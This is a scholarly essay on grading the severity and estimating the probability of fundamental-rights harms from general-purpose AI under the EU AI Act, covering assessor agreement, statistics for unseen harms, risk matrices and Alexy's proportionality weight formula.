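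Gasiola and colleagues are more hopeful about using numbers. They point out that economists infer how much people value things from the order in which they prefer them. They suggest that if courts rank enough interferences with rights against each other, an observer might similarly work out how much weight courts give to each. This could work in areas with a lot of case law. For general-purpose AI, there are few judgments so far, and each depends on the purpose of a particular use, so the rankings may not carry over to other uses.

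### Would another assessor choose the same grade?

A grade is useful for comparing scenarios only if it depends mainly on the scenario and not on the assessor. Murphy and Matthews (2026), in *Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective*, observe that companies' current methods rely heavily on subjective judgement. FRIAct also leaves a lot of room for subjective judgement. If only some of a system's data comes with guarantees of quality, as may happen when an outside supplier has trained the model, the assessor may choose any risk level from 2 to 10, so two careful assessors who give the same answer to the question could still differ by eight points.

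The wording of the answers also leaves room for interpretation. The level for oversight is 1 or 2 if a human decides and the AI only provides extra information, but between 5 and 10 if the decision relies on the AI and a human can override it. LoanLens arguably fits either description, depending on how attentive the bank's employees are.

Researchers can measure agreement by giving the same scenarios to assessors who work separately. The share of identical grades is a poor measure on its own, because two people who call almost everything "low" will often agree by accident. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for this:

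κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose two assessors each grade 80 of 100 scenarios as low and 20 as high, and they agree on 74. They would agree on about 68 by chance (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68), so kappa is only (0.74 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.19, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. With more than two grades, a weighted kappa counts a disagreement between low and very high as worse than one between low and medium, although the researcher again has to choose how much worse.

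Reference cases would probably improve agreement between assessors more than finer scales. Teachers who mark essays often start with a few sample essays whose marks they have already discussed. For each right, a regulator could publish a dozen examples of interference, ordered by severity, with reasons for each grade. An assessor could then judge whether a new harm is worse than the third example and milder than the fourth. This only requires the assessor to rank harms, and it also works for a use that nobody foresaw, as long as somebody has since described how it affects people.

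Assessors could agree closely on a grade and still be wrong. Ten bankers might all rate the effort of challenging a refused loan at 2 because they know how to lodge a complaint, while the applicants, if asked, might rate it at 8. An average of 5 would describe neither group's experience. It would be better to record both grades and find out why applicants find complaining so difficult.

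## Estimating the probability of harms not yet seen

The AI Act defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity, so an assessor who has graded severity must still estimate probability. For a general-purpose model, there are often no records on which to base that estimate. The benefits office does not count the phrases that chatbots leave out of the claims it receives, and nobody can count the harms from unreported uses.

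### Probability of what?

A 40% chance of rain can mean that it rained on 40% of similar past days, or that it will rain for 40% of the day, in which case rain is practically certain. Gasiola and colleagues use this example to show that a probability means little unless we know which event it describes. For a chatbot, the event could be harm in a single conversation or harm in at least one conversation over a year.

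If a chatbot causes a certain harm once in a million conversations, and people have ten million conversations with it every day, it will cause that harm ten times a day on average, or 3,650 times a year.

| Event | Probability |
|---|---|
| One particular conversation causes the harm | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| A person who has five conversations a day meets the harm within a year | about 1 in 550 |
| The harm happens at least once on a given day | 99.995% |

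A provider could truthfully report any of these figures. The probability of harm to one person over a set period is usually the most informative, because rights belong to people. That person may never have used the chatbot. An average over all conversations also doesn't show who is at risk. If all ten harms fall on 500 people a day whose benefit claims an official has summarised with the chatbot, each of them faces a risk of 1 in 50.

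The choice of event matters just as much for small harms that add up. Gasiola and colleagues give the example of social media, where each post may affect a user's mental health only slightly. An assessor who rates posts one at a time will find little risk. They recommend that assessors report estimates under several definitions of the event, which takes little extra work because the underlying data is often the same.

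Harms also accumulate differently if they have a common cause. Suppose each of ten letting agencies has a one-in-five chance of rejecting an applicant because of her clumsy prose. If the agencies judge her independently, the chance that all ten reject her for this reason is about one in ten million. If they all use the same model and it always gives the same result, the chance is one in five. The probability per application is the same in both cases, so an assessor who reports only that figure will miss the cumulative effect.

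### What a clean record proves

If an event has not happened in *n* cases, and *n* is greater than 30, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/*n*. This formula is now known as the *rule of three*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded surgeons of it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, after those who had taken up keyhole surgery began in the 1990s to report series of operations with no deaths or complications.

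The rule follows from the chance of *n* clean tests in a row, which is (1 − *p*)ⁿ if a harm has probability *p* in each test. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so such a long clean run would be unlikely if *p* were any higher.

If testers hold 10,000 conversations with a chatbot and find no harm, the harm could still occur in up to 3 of every 10,000 conversations. At ten million conversations a day, that rate would mean up to 3,000 harms a day. To bring the limit down to ten a day, the testers would need three million conversations without a harm.

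Some statisticians would estimate the probability of an event that has never occurred as zero. Gasiola and colleagues point out that this rewards a provider for collecting little data, which is one form of the "risk hacking" they warn about. The rule of three removes this incentive because its upper limit on the probability falls as the number of tests grows. If no harm occurs, the limit is 3% after 100 tests and 0.03% after 10,000.

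Treating the limit as a best guess is misleading, however. In medicine, regulators' guidance recommends the rule for side effects that doctors first report after a drug is on sale. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, this can make some of them appear more frequent than they are. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining several limits makes the overestimate larger. If the 10,000 tests revealed none of 20 different harms, adding up the 20 limits would give 60 in 10,000, but the limit for any of the 20 occurring is only 3 in 10,000.

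*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends Bayesian statistics for such cases. The analyst starts with a *prior*, which expresses what she believes about the probability before the tests, and then updates it with the results. The choice of prior matters a great deal when there are no events to learn from. After 10,000 tests without a harm, two standard priors for people who claim no prior knowledge give estimates of about 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 20,000, or 1,000 and 500 harms a day. The paper therefore advises analysts to put everything they know into the prior and to be "candid" rather than "conservative". If earlier versions of a chatbot dropped qualifications from one summary in fifty, for example, it would be odd to ignore that when choosing a prior for the new version.

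Testers also have to recognise the harm when it happens. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, suggests asking how thoroughly a study looked for harm, how many patients it included and how long it followed them. A tester who reads a fluent summary without the original file will not notice that "on a good day" is missing. If testers catch only half of the harms, the limit doubles to 6 in 10,000. Testing single conversations will not reveal that officials lose the habit of reading files.

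### When use differs from the tests

The rule of three holds only if the tests resemble a random sample of real use. If 100 of the 10,000 test conversations concern benefit claims, the limit for benefit claims is 3%, a hundred times the overall limit. If none of them do, the tests give no limit for that use. This can happen with any unforeseen use, because nobody deliberately included it in the tests.

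How people use a model also changes after testing. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) warns that inputs that were very rare in training can become much more common later, especially when people search for inputs that make the model misbehave.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found a way to learn more from a small test. They do not merely record whether a query produced a harmful answer. They estimate how likely it is to do so, because even a query that the model nearly always refuses may succeed once in a thousand attempts. If people send *n* queries with the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the chance of at least one harmful answer is:

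1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ)

A few queries with a high probability of producing harmful outputs often account for most of this risk. Jones and colleagues found that the highest probabilities rise regularly as the number of queries grows, so they can fit a curve to the ten highest values in a test and extend it. They forecast the risk for 90,000 queries about dangerous chemicals and biological substances from a test of 900. In 86% of cases, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) proposes another efficient method for estimating the probability of harmful outputs and suggests using the results in decisions about release.

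Such forecasts improve on counting failures, but they cover only more of the same kind of use. Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution. Their method also requires a program to recognise the harm in an answer, for example by finding the word "bleach" in instructions for making chlorine gas. A list of five tenants does not by itself show discrimination. An assessor could adapt the method by running each query twice with different surnames and counting a changed list as harmful, but would first have to think of testing surnames.

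### Room for the unlisted

Kaplan and Garrick (1981) added the extra entry to their list of scenarios in reply to critics of a well-known American study of reactor accidents, who distrusted any incomplete list. They wanted to address this worry by asking what probability the unlisted scenarios should have, and they proposed to answer with Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a prior probability in light of evidence. Their evidence was that no unlisted accident had happened in all the years similar plants had been running. If one had, engineers would have added it to the list.

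This last step is a weakness because every surprise moves onto the list as soon as it happens, so the count of unlisted accidents always returns to zero. Counting how often the list has to be extended would be more informative. La Malfa and colleagues, for example, had to add a category to their generated scenarios after looking at real cases. Suppose an assessor checks 200 incidents reported after a list was finished and finds that 30 fit no scenario on it. The extra entry should then account for roughly 15% of reported incidents, and probably a larger share of unreported ones. A reactor accident is hard to overlook, but the letting agent's applicants do not know that anything has happened to them.

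Assessors also cannot describe the entry's consequences, because nobody can say whose rights an unknown scenario affects, how seriously, or whether the user's aim could justify the effect. They can use the entry only as a general reason for caution.

Kaplan and Garrick add that an incomplete list of scenarios is no argument against building reactors, because the list for every alternative is incomplete too. The same applies to the benefits office, where banning chatbots could also have effects nobody has thought of. But the office has decades of experience reading claims by hand and very little with chatbots, so the unforeseen risks of the two methods are unlikely to be equal.

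Alan Turing and his colleague I. J. Good developed a different approach while they were breaking German ciphers in the Second World War. The *Good-Turing estimate* gives the probability that the next observation will be of a type that has not appeared before:

probability of a new type ≈ number of types seen exactly once / number of observations

Any observation in the sample could have come last, and it would then have been new only if its type appeared nowhere else in the sample. The share of observations whose type appears only once therefore shows how often new types are still turning up.

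In an example from *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026), a language model gives 15 responses with six different meanings. One meaning appears eight times, two appear twice each and three appear once. The estimated probability of an unseen meaning is the share of responses whose meaning appears only once, which is 3/15, or 0.20. The true probability is 0.21, but the estimate is this close partly by luck. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the worst-case average squared error at about 0.61/*n*, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.2 for 15 observations and 0.025 for 1,000.

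Suppose a provider draws 1,000 conversations at random, sorts them by use and finds 40 uses that appear only once. Then about 4% of all conversations, or 400,000 a day, involve uses missing from the sample. Few other methods let a provider estimate how common unforeseen uses are.

The estimate assumes that the sample is random and that people keep using the chatbot in the same ways. It also depends on how the provider categorises uses. If the provider files the letting agent's request under "summarising text", fewer uses will appear only once and the estimate will fall. Nor does the estimate measure harm. Most of the uses it covers are probably harmless, but one that makes up 0.01% of conversations could cause people to lose their homes. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the idea to situations that have appeared, but too rarely for a system to handle them reliably. This would suit a provider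 whose sample contains only two benefit claims.

Applying the Good-Turing estimate to lists of imagined risks would be a mistake. In the study by Fröhling and colleagues, the estimate would have been close to zero after the language model's later runs, yet specialists still found missing risks. It would have correctly predicted that the model would add little new to its list, but not which harms can occur.

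### Breaking a scenario into steps

An assessor without data on a whole scenario may have some on its parts. Researchers at SaferAI, a non-profit organisation, have developed this idea for general-purpose AI. They observe in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) that other researchers often work on scenarios and on numbers separately. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, combine the two. For deliberate misuse, they calculate:

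expected harm per year = number of actors × attempts per actor × probability of success × harm per success

Murray, Quarks and colleagues have tested scenario-based risk estimation most thoroughly on cyberattacks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) covers nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states, and divides each attack into steps. The researchers first used past attacks to estimate the risk without AI. They then asked how each factor in that estimate would change if the attackers had a model that could solve hacking tasks of a given difficulty.

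Nine cybersecurity experts answered this question for one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized business. For each factor, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident they were that the true value lay in that range. They then discussed and revised their estimates. With ten factors and five levels of difficulty, each expert had to make 50 estimates, so the researchers used a language model for the other scenarios, prompting it to answer as five experts with different backgrounds. Finally, a computer drew a value for every factor from these ranges, calculated the yearly damage, and repeated this many times. This *Monte Carlo simulation* produces a range of outcomes with their probabilities.

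The AI systems of late 2025 increased the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios. The language model and the human experts both assessed the ransomware scenario. Their probability estimates were broadly similar, differing by up to 6% on average, but the model's estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Multiplying the factors compounded these differences, so the increase in total risk could be more than ten times larger in the human estimates. The apparent fall in risk in the other two scenarios is partly an artefact of the language model's estimates. Its ranges were narrower than those the researchers had used for attacks without AI, which cut off the highest values and lowered the average.

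Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures, but argue that publishing numbers still helps experts see where they disagree. The comparison of human and machine estimates supports this, since it shows that the dispute is mainly about how many attacks there will be and how much damage they will do.

The main methodological dispute is over how finely to divide a scenario. In an online discussion of SaferAI's work, *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a critic suspects that asking experts directly about the outcome would be better. Murray and colleagues note that small steps are easier to estimate and show where a safeguard would help most, but that an expert who judges the whole attack can allow for routes nobody has written down. Models of this kind normally have a "leak" term for such routes, much like Kaplan and Garrick's extra entry. The method is weakest on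 unforeseen harms because Murray and colleagues set this term to zero for simplicity and, as they concede, favoured attacks with precedents and probably underestimate extreme losses.

The critic also objects that AI is very different from nuclear power, where this kind of modelling is well established. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), an earlier SaferAI study, cites the American nuclear regulator's successful use of expert estimates. But a nuclear expert knows the plant's design and purpose. In the discussion, SaferAI accepts the objection for AI that escapes human control but is less sure that it applies to cyberattacks.

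### From cyberattacks to discrimination and privacy

Murray and colleagues designed their method for risks with an actor, a sequence of steps and a measurable harm, and they do not claim that it works for bias. The theft of applicants' letters from the chatbot company fits well because a thief has to break in, find the letters and copy them. An assessor could measure the harm by counting the people affected at each grade of severity, since money would be a poor measure.

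Discrimination by a letting agent involves no attacker and perhaps no intention. Even so, each factor has a rough equivalent:

| Factor in a cyberattack | Equivalent in tenant selection | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | Letting agents who shortlist with a chatbot | Survey of agencies |
| Attacks per attacker | Shortlists per agent per year | Agencies' records |
| Probability of success | Chance that a foreign surname costs an applicant a place | Repeated runs with different surnames |
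| Damage per attack | How serious the loss of a place is | Severity grades, interviews with tenants |

If 2,000 agents each draw up 50 shortlists a year, and someone is left off 2% of them because of their surname, that makes 2,000 cases a year. Most of the evidence for this estimate is easier to obtain than facts about criminals, who rarely disclose their failed attempts.

SaferAI's baseline is also useful here, since letting agents discriminated before chatbots existed. If agents used to exclude applicants from 3% of shortlists because of their surnames, the chatbot has reduced the number of cases by 1,000. That would matter to a housing ministry, but it would not justify the treatment of the 2,000 people whom the chatbot disadvantaged.

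Cumulative effects are harder to include. For simplicity, Murray and colleagues treat alternative routes to the same harm as independent, but the ten agencies show that this assumption can be badly wrong when everyone uses the same model. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025) also divides a process into parts and simulates the losses, but requires the analyst to specify how the parts depend on each other. An assessor could use this method to represent a shared model, but only if they know that the agencies share one. Neither approach fits the loss of free expression when people fear surveillance, because that loss has no clear moment of success or failure to which a probability could apply.

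### Decisions without probabilities

Analysts speak of *deep uncertainty* when people do not know the probabilities or cannot agree on them. They can then use *robust decision-making*, which involves comparing safeguards across many scenarios and looking for one that works tolerably well in nearly all of them.

Suppose the benefits office compares three safeguards and grades the harm to claimants that would remain:

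| Safeguard | Officers follow the rules | Officers use chatbots secretly | The mistake has nothing to do with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on chatbots | Low | High | High |
| Officers confirm that they have read the file | Low | High | Medium |
| Provisional payments until an appeal is decided | Medium | Medium | Medium |

A manager who wants to avoid the worst outcome would choose provisional payments, although another option is better if officers follow the rules. She can make this choice without probabilities, and ordinal grades are enough because she only has to know which outcome is worse. Provisional payments would also help with uses that are not in the table if the harm is a wrongful refusal. The ban helps only against the danger the office designed it for.

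Probability still influences the choice of scenarios. The ban no longer looks worse if the assessment includes a scenario, even a far-fetched one, in which provisional payments bankrupt the office and all claimants lose their money. The manager therefore has to decide which scenarios are plausible enough to include.

*Potential surprise theory*, which the economist G. L. S. Shackle developed in the mid-twentieth century, offers one way to assess harms not yet seen. It asks how surprised a person would be if a scenario came true. The probabilities of all scenarios must add up to one, so adding a scenario lowers the probabilities of others. Degrees of surprise do not have to add up to a fixed total, so an assessor can find a hundred different uses of a chatbot equally unsurprising. Derbyshire (2026), in *Potential Surprise Theory as a Practical and Theoretical Cornerstone*, recommends the theory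 for risk analysis, which must always rely on the knowledge available at the time. The theory suits a growing list of scenarios, but the results depend on who the assessor is, since a benefits claimant may not be surprised by a harm that astonishes a software engineer.

Assessors can also give a range instead of a single probability. *Scenario comprehensiveness in risk analysis* judges a set of scenarios by whether it allows a firm conclusion about safety. In its example, the risk still ranges from 3.3% to 86% after computer simulations, so the set may be incomplete. A range this wide can still be enough for some decisions. If keeping chatbot summaries out of the appeal file is worth the trouble at a 3% risk, the office can do it without finding out whether the true figure is 10% or 80%.

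## Combining severity and probability, and weighing rights against each other

The AI Act defines risk as a "combination" of probability and severity but does not explain how to combine them. Two assessors who agree on both can therefore still disagree about the risk.

### Three readings of "combination"

Gasiola and colleagues describe three ways to read the word. The most familiar is *expected harm*. The assessor multiplies the probability *P* of each possible harm *E* by its severity *s*, then adds up the results:

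expected harm = Σ *P*(*E*) × *s*(*E*)

Kaplan and Garrick avoided multiplying severity by probability because the product can hide a rare catastrophe. Multiplication also requires severity to be measured as a quantity, not ranked in ordinal grades.

An assessor who puts *severity first* estimates probability only for harms above a certain severity threshold. This saves work, because probability is often harder to estimate. Starting with probability can give a different result, because harms that fail the first test are not assessed further.

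In *balancing*, the assessor considers the expected harm without regulation, the benefits of the system's purpose, how much regulation would reduce the harm, and what regulation would cost providers, deployers and authorities. The right risk category is the lowest one that brings the balance to an acceptable level.

Suppose, for illustration, that an assessor could measure severity on a scale from 0 to 100. She looks more closely at any harm with an expected value of at least 1 or, if she prioritizes severity, at any harm with a severity of at least 50.

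| Harm | Severity | Probability | Expected harm | Closer look under expected harm? | Closer look under severity first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A wrong prediction keeps a defendant in prison for years | 95 | 0.5% | 0.475 | No | Yes |
| A misleading summary costs a claimant her benefit | 60 | 2% | 1.2 | Yes | Yes |
| A company stores a tenant's letter for too long | 3 | 80% | 2.4 | Yes | No |

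The stored letter has the highest expected harm of the three. Balancing could change any of these results, because it also depends on what the court, the benefits office or the letting agent gains.

Putting severity first helps the defendant only if the assessor does not then multiply severity by probability, because his 0.475 would fall below the threshold again. Gasiola and colleagues suggest giving probability a more limited role. If a very severe harm is very unlikely, the system might move from prohibited to high-risk, but its provider would still have duties.

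### Does the AI Act put severity first?

Gasiola and colleagues argue that the Act combines balancing with a severity-first approach. The exceptions to its bans show that purpose matters. As evidence that severity comes first, they cite the ban on police use of real-time facial recognition and similar systems in public places, which applies, with some exceptions, however likely the harm is. They also read Annex III as a list of uses with severe effects. Probability matters later, when a provider argues that its system poses no significant risk and should be exempt.

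The facial recognition ban is weaker evidence than it appears because it is consistent with both readings. A camera that scans a crowd interferes with the privacy of everyone in it, so the probability of interference is close to 100% and the expected harm is high too. Annex III is better evidence, although the legislators never published severity ratings for the uses it lists.

Putting severity first also has practical advantages. It requires only a ranking of harms, so an assessor can begin before anyone knows how often a harm occurs, which is usually unknown for a new use of a general-purpose model. But this approach is poor at detecting cumulative effects. It excludes the stored letter at the first step, even if the company has stored a million such letters. The assessor can prevent this by counting the number of people affected as part of severity, as the Council of Europe's HUDERIA method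 does.

### Choosing the convenient reading

Because the law leaves the method open, providers and deployers can engage in "risk hacking" without falsifying any data. In the table above, the maker of the prediction tool would prefer the expected-harm method, while the company that stores letters would prefer the severity-first method. The Act also gives providers an opportunity to do this by relying on them to decide whether they qualify for an exemption and to manage the risks of high-risk systems.

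Any balancing has to take place within a single scenario, because the aim of one use cannot justify an interference with a right by another. The provider of a general-purpose model would gain the most from balancing across scenarios, since it could weigh millions of useful conversations against a few thousand harmful ones.

Gasiola and colleagues recommend estimating probability under several definitions. An authority could apply the same approach to combining severity and probability. It could require providers to report the result under all three readings, then investigate any harm that is acceptable under only one or two.

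### A matrix for the four risk categories

Novelli and colleagues combine severity and likelihood in a matrix, whose cells contain the four risk categories they find in the Act:

| Severity | 0–20% | 20–40% | 40–60% | 60–80% | 80–100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major | Limited | High | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |
| Serious | Minimal | High | High | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |
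| Moderate | Minimal | Limited | High | High | High |
| Light | Minimal | Minimal | Limited | High | High |
| Negligible | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Limited | Limited |

Most of the table looks sensible, except the left-hand column. A serious harm with a probability of 19% counts as minimal risk, for which the Act imposes almost no duties. If a court used such a tool on 10,000 defendants, about 1,900 would suffer serious harm. A major harm with the same probability counts as limited risk, the same category as a negligible harm that is almost certain. Also, when the probability of a serious harm rises from 19% to 21%, the risk goes from minimal to high, skipping limited.

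For general-purpose AI, the left-hand column matters most. In the examples so far, a benefits claimant faces a risk of 2%, and a person is left off 2% of the letting agents' shortlists because of a foreign surname. At such probabilities, every harm less severe than "major" counts as a minimal risk. The matrix also does not specify whether to count harm per conversation or per day. This choice could move the same harm to the opposite side of the table, which leaves plenty of room for risk hacking.

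Novelli and colleagues acknowledge that others might fill in the cells differently, for example by rating a moderate harm with a probability of 20–40% as high-risk. The width of the columns is a bigger problem than the rating in any single cell. An assessor could split the left-hand column at 1% and 0.1%, define likelihood as the chance that one affected person suffers the harm within a year, and treat every major harm as at least high-risk.

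### What risk matrices get wrong

Some of these faults are common to risk matrices in general. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, examined the mathematics of matrices that organisations use in areas ranging from terrorism to motorway construction, and found that a typical matrix may correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. A matrix can give very different risks the same rating, and can rate a smaller risk higher than a larger one.

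The matrix above has this last fault. Suppose the benefits office measures severity by how long a claimant goes without money, with two months for each level, so that "light" means two to four months and "serious" means six to eight. One mistake has a probability of 19% and would leave a claimant without money for 7.5 months. Another has a probability of 61% and would do so for 2.1 months. The expected time without money is about 1.4 months for the first mistake and 1.3 months for the second, yet the matrix rates the larger risk as minimal and the smaller one as high.

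Cox warns that when severe harms are rare and frequent harms are mild, a risk matrix can be "worse than useless", meaning that it leads to worse decisions than choosing at random. Harms to rights may well follow this pattern, since people tend to notice and correct a system that often causes severe harm.

This comparison treats expected harm as the correct measure of risk. One could fairly defend some matrices for departing from it by arguing that severity should come first. That defence does not work for Novelli and colleagues' matrix, which gives the lower rating to the more severe mistake.

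*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) argues for fully quantitative assessment, with ranges of values, probability distributions and ratio scales, on which one harm can be exactly twice another. For harm to rights, this is realistic only for probability. An assessor can replace a probability band of "0–20%" with an estimated range such as 1–4%, but has no comparable unit for the severity of an unfair trial.

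### Alexy's proportionality test

A matrix leaves out an AI system's benefits. Novelli and colleagues therefore treat its result as provisional and check it with the proportionality test of Robert Alexy, a German legal philosopher. In his theory, rights and public goals are *principles* that the state should fulfil as far as possible, so the state needs a way to decide between them when they conflict. *Constitutional Rights and Proportionality* (Alexy, 2014) illustrates the test's three parts with judgments of Germany's Federal Constitutional Court.

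A measure must be *suitable*, meaning that it promotes its aim. A German law required falconers to pass a shooting test to get a licence. The court struck down the requirement because a shooting test does not promote the proper practice of falconry.

The measure must also be *necessary*, meaning that no milder measure would work as well. Germany banned Easter rabbits and Santa Clauses made of puffed rice to protect customers who might mistake them for chocolate. The court found that a label would have protected customers just as well.

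Finally, *proportionality in the narrower sense*, or balancing, means that the more a measure harms one principle, the more important it must be to satisfy the other. In *On Balancing and Subsumption* (2003), Alexy gives the example of health warnings on cigarettes, which have a weighty reason and interfere only lightly with the tobacco companies' freedom to do business.

The letting agent's conduct would probably fail the necessity test, so no one would have to weigh the rights against each other. Pasting in forty letters is a suitable way to save time, but she could save just as much if applicants filled in a short form without names.

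### The weight formula

For the balancing stage, Alexy proposes the *weight formula*. If a measure interferes with principle A in order to protect principle B, then:

weight of A = (interference with A × abstract weight of A × reliability for A) / (importance of B × abstract weight of B × reliability for B)

The *importance* of B is how much B would be harmed without the measure. *Abstract weight* is how much a principle counts before anyone looks at the case. Life, for instance, has more abstract weight than a general freedom to do as one likes. *Reliability* is how certain the facts are. Alexy grades interference and importance as light (1), moderate (2) or serious (4), and uses the same scores for abstract weight. Reliability is 1 for certain facts, ½ for plausible ones and ¼ for those that are not evidently false.

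If the result is above 1, principle A outweighs principle B and the measure is unconstitutional. If it is below 1, principle B outweighs principle A. If it is exactly 1, the two weigh the same and the state may choose between them.

A case about the satirical magazine *Titanic* shows how this works. The magazine called a paraplegic army officer a "born murderer" and, in a later issue, a "cripple". A lower court ordered it to pay him 12,000 marks. The Constitutional Court regarded the damages as a serious interference with free expression, which scores 4. "Born murderer" belonged to a series of silly captions that also called the federal president a "born citizen", so the harm to the officer was moderate at most, which scores 2. The ratio is 4/2 = 2, and the magazine did not have to pay for that phrase. "Cripple" humiliated him because of his disability, a serious harm that scores 4. The ratio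 is then 4/4 = 1, and the court let the award stand.

### Scoring a ban on the reoffending tool

Novelli and colleagues apply the formula to the AI Act's risk categories. Principle A becomes the value that an AI system serves, with which the rules interfere, and principle B becomes the value that the system endangers. They omit reliability to keep the explanation simple, and they use four scores:

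| Score | Interference by the risk category | Importance of the endangered value |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | Unacceptable (a ban) | Major |
| 4 | High | Severe |
| 2 | Limited | Moderate |
| 1 | Minimal | Light |

Under this approach, a category is appropriate if the result is between 1 and 4. A result below 1 means the rules are too soft, and a result above 4 means they are too strict.

In the paper's example, the tool that predicts reoffending serves public safety but endangers the principle that punishment requires personal guilt. Public safety and the guilt principle both have an abstract weight of 4, and the importance of protecting the guilt principle is also 4. A ban scores (16 × 4)/(4 × 4) = 4, which is just within the range, so the ban is acceptable. If the importance of protecting the principle is only 2, the ban scores (16 × 4)/(2 × 4) = 8 and is too strict.

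Novelli and colleagues do not calculate what happens if the Act treats the tool as high-risk. The result is (4 × 4)/(4 × 4) = 1, which is also acceptable. The test therefore cannot decide between banning the tool and allowing it under strict rules, which is the most important question about it. The same thing happens at most levels of importance, if the abstract weights are equal:

| Importance of the endangered value | Acceptable risk categories |
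|---|---|
| Major (16) | Unacceptable |
| Severe (4) | Unacceptable, high |
| Moderate (2) | High, limited |
| Light (1) | High, limited, minimal |

The necessity test could settle some of these cases. If strict rules protected defendants as well as a ban would, the ban would be unnecessary. Novelli and colleagues describe this step but do not apply it in their example.

They also depart from their own scale in several places. In the example, they give 16 to the Act's "high-risk" category, which should score 4, and they call an importance of 2 "light", although light is 1. They describe the scores as a geometric sequence, but it jumps from 4 to 16, and two of their other calculations use the missing 8. Most of these slips are harmless, but the jump affects whether a ban is acceptable. If a ban scored 8 instead of 16, it would remain acceptable even at an importance of 2, because 8/2 = 4.

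### Why the range starts at 1

Under Alexy's rule, a ban that scores 4 should fail, because any score above 1 means that the restricted principle prevails. Novelli and colleagues accept such a ban because they take their range from industrial plant safety.

British safety law requires companies to keep risks "as low as reasonably practicable", or *ALARP*. Under this principle, some risks are intolerable and others are so small that nobody needs to act. Between the two, a company has to keep reducing the risk until the extra cost or effort would be grossly disproportionate to the extra safety. A company may therefore have to adopt a safety measure that costs somewhat more than its benefits are worth, which ordinary cost-benefit analysis would not require.

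When the ratio is below 1, the rules sacrifice less than they protect, so the regulator should demand more. Between 1 and 4, they sacrifice more than they protect, but not grossly more. The threshold of 4 for "grossly more" is Novelli and colleagues' own proposal.

ALARP has a limited place in EU law. The European Commission sued the United Kingdom over a similar phrase in its workplace safety law, and the Court of Justice dismissed the case in 2007 without deciding whether the principle itself was compatible with EU rules. Teichmann (2026), in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, nevertheless applies ALARP to Article 9(5) of the AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level. He takes this to mean that providers must keep reducing risk until further measures would be grossly disproportionate. He also notes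 that the Act sets no numerical limit on acceptable bias or intrusion into privacy.

ALARP and Alexy's test lead to different decisions about the reoffending tool. A regulator who followed ALARP would choose the strictest measure that is not grossly disproportionate, which is the ban. Under Alexy's test, the ban fails, while treating the tool as high-risk results in a stalemate and is therefore within the legislator's discretion. Alexy considers a similar proposal by the legal scholar Ralf Poscher to prohibit only gross disproportionality. He sees this as the ordinary test plus some freedom for the state to get the balance slightly wrong, and he leaves open whether that freedom can be justified.

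Erring on the side of caution is easier to justify in a factory, because a chemical company that spends too much on safety mainly loses money. If a regulator bans a tool that does predict violence, the harm falls on future victims, who also have rights.

ALARP also compares *extra* cost with *extra* safety. In the example, the guilt principle has an importance of 4 whichever category the regulator chooses. But if high-risk rules already prevented most wrongful predictions, the additional protection from a ban might be only moderately important. The ban would then score 8 and fail even by Novelli and colleagues' standard.

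### Leaving out reliability

The reliability of the facts may be the most important term in the formula for general-purpose AI, although omitting it makes the formula easier to explain. Alexy shows its effect with a judgment on cannabis. The German court upheld the criminal ban although the evidence that it was needed to protect public health was only plausible, which halves the weight of that aim. The result then stays at or below 1 only if the ban is at most a moderate interference with personal freedom. Applying the formula reveals this assumption, which a critic of the judgment could dispute.

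Alexy's full formula takes account of how reliable the evidence is, which would often disadvantage the people at risk from a new model. Suppose a ban on using the model in court would seriously interfere with efficient trials. The model might seriously harm defendants, but that claim is only "not evidently false". With equal abstract weights, the ban scores (4 × 1)/(4 × ¼) = 4 and fails. With solid evidence of the same harm, it would score 1 and be permissible. A provider could therefore defend its model by not looking for harms, as it can when an assessor treats unobserved harms as impossible.

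An assessor can reduce this problem by applying the same standard to the benefits. If the claim that the model makes trials more efficient is also untested, both reliabilities are ¼ and the result returns to 1.

### Rights as boundaries

Some lawyers object to combining severity and probability or weighing rights against each other at all. Karen Yeung and Lee Bygrave, whom Gasiola and colleagues cite, see fundamental rights as moral boundaries on what public and private bodies may do. They accept that violations differ in scale and culpability, but doubt that anyone can simply rank them from trivial to serious. On this view, even a large benefit does not justify crossing the boundary.

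Part of the answer to this objection is that interferences with a right vary in seriousness, whereas a violation either exists or does not. A court has to assess how serious an interference is before it can decide whether it is a violation. Gasiola and colleagues cite judgments in which the EU's Court of Justice does this, including *La Quadrature du Net*, a case about the storage of communications data. They also argue that putting severity first prevents the core of a right from being traded off, because harm to that core always outweighs the system's purpose.

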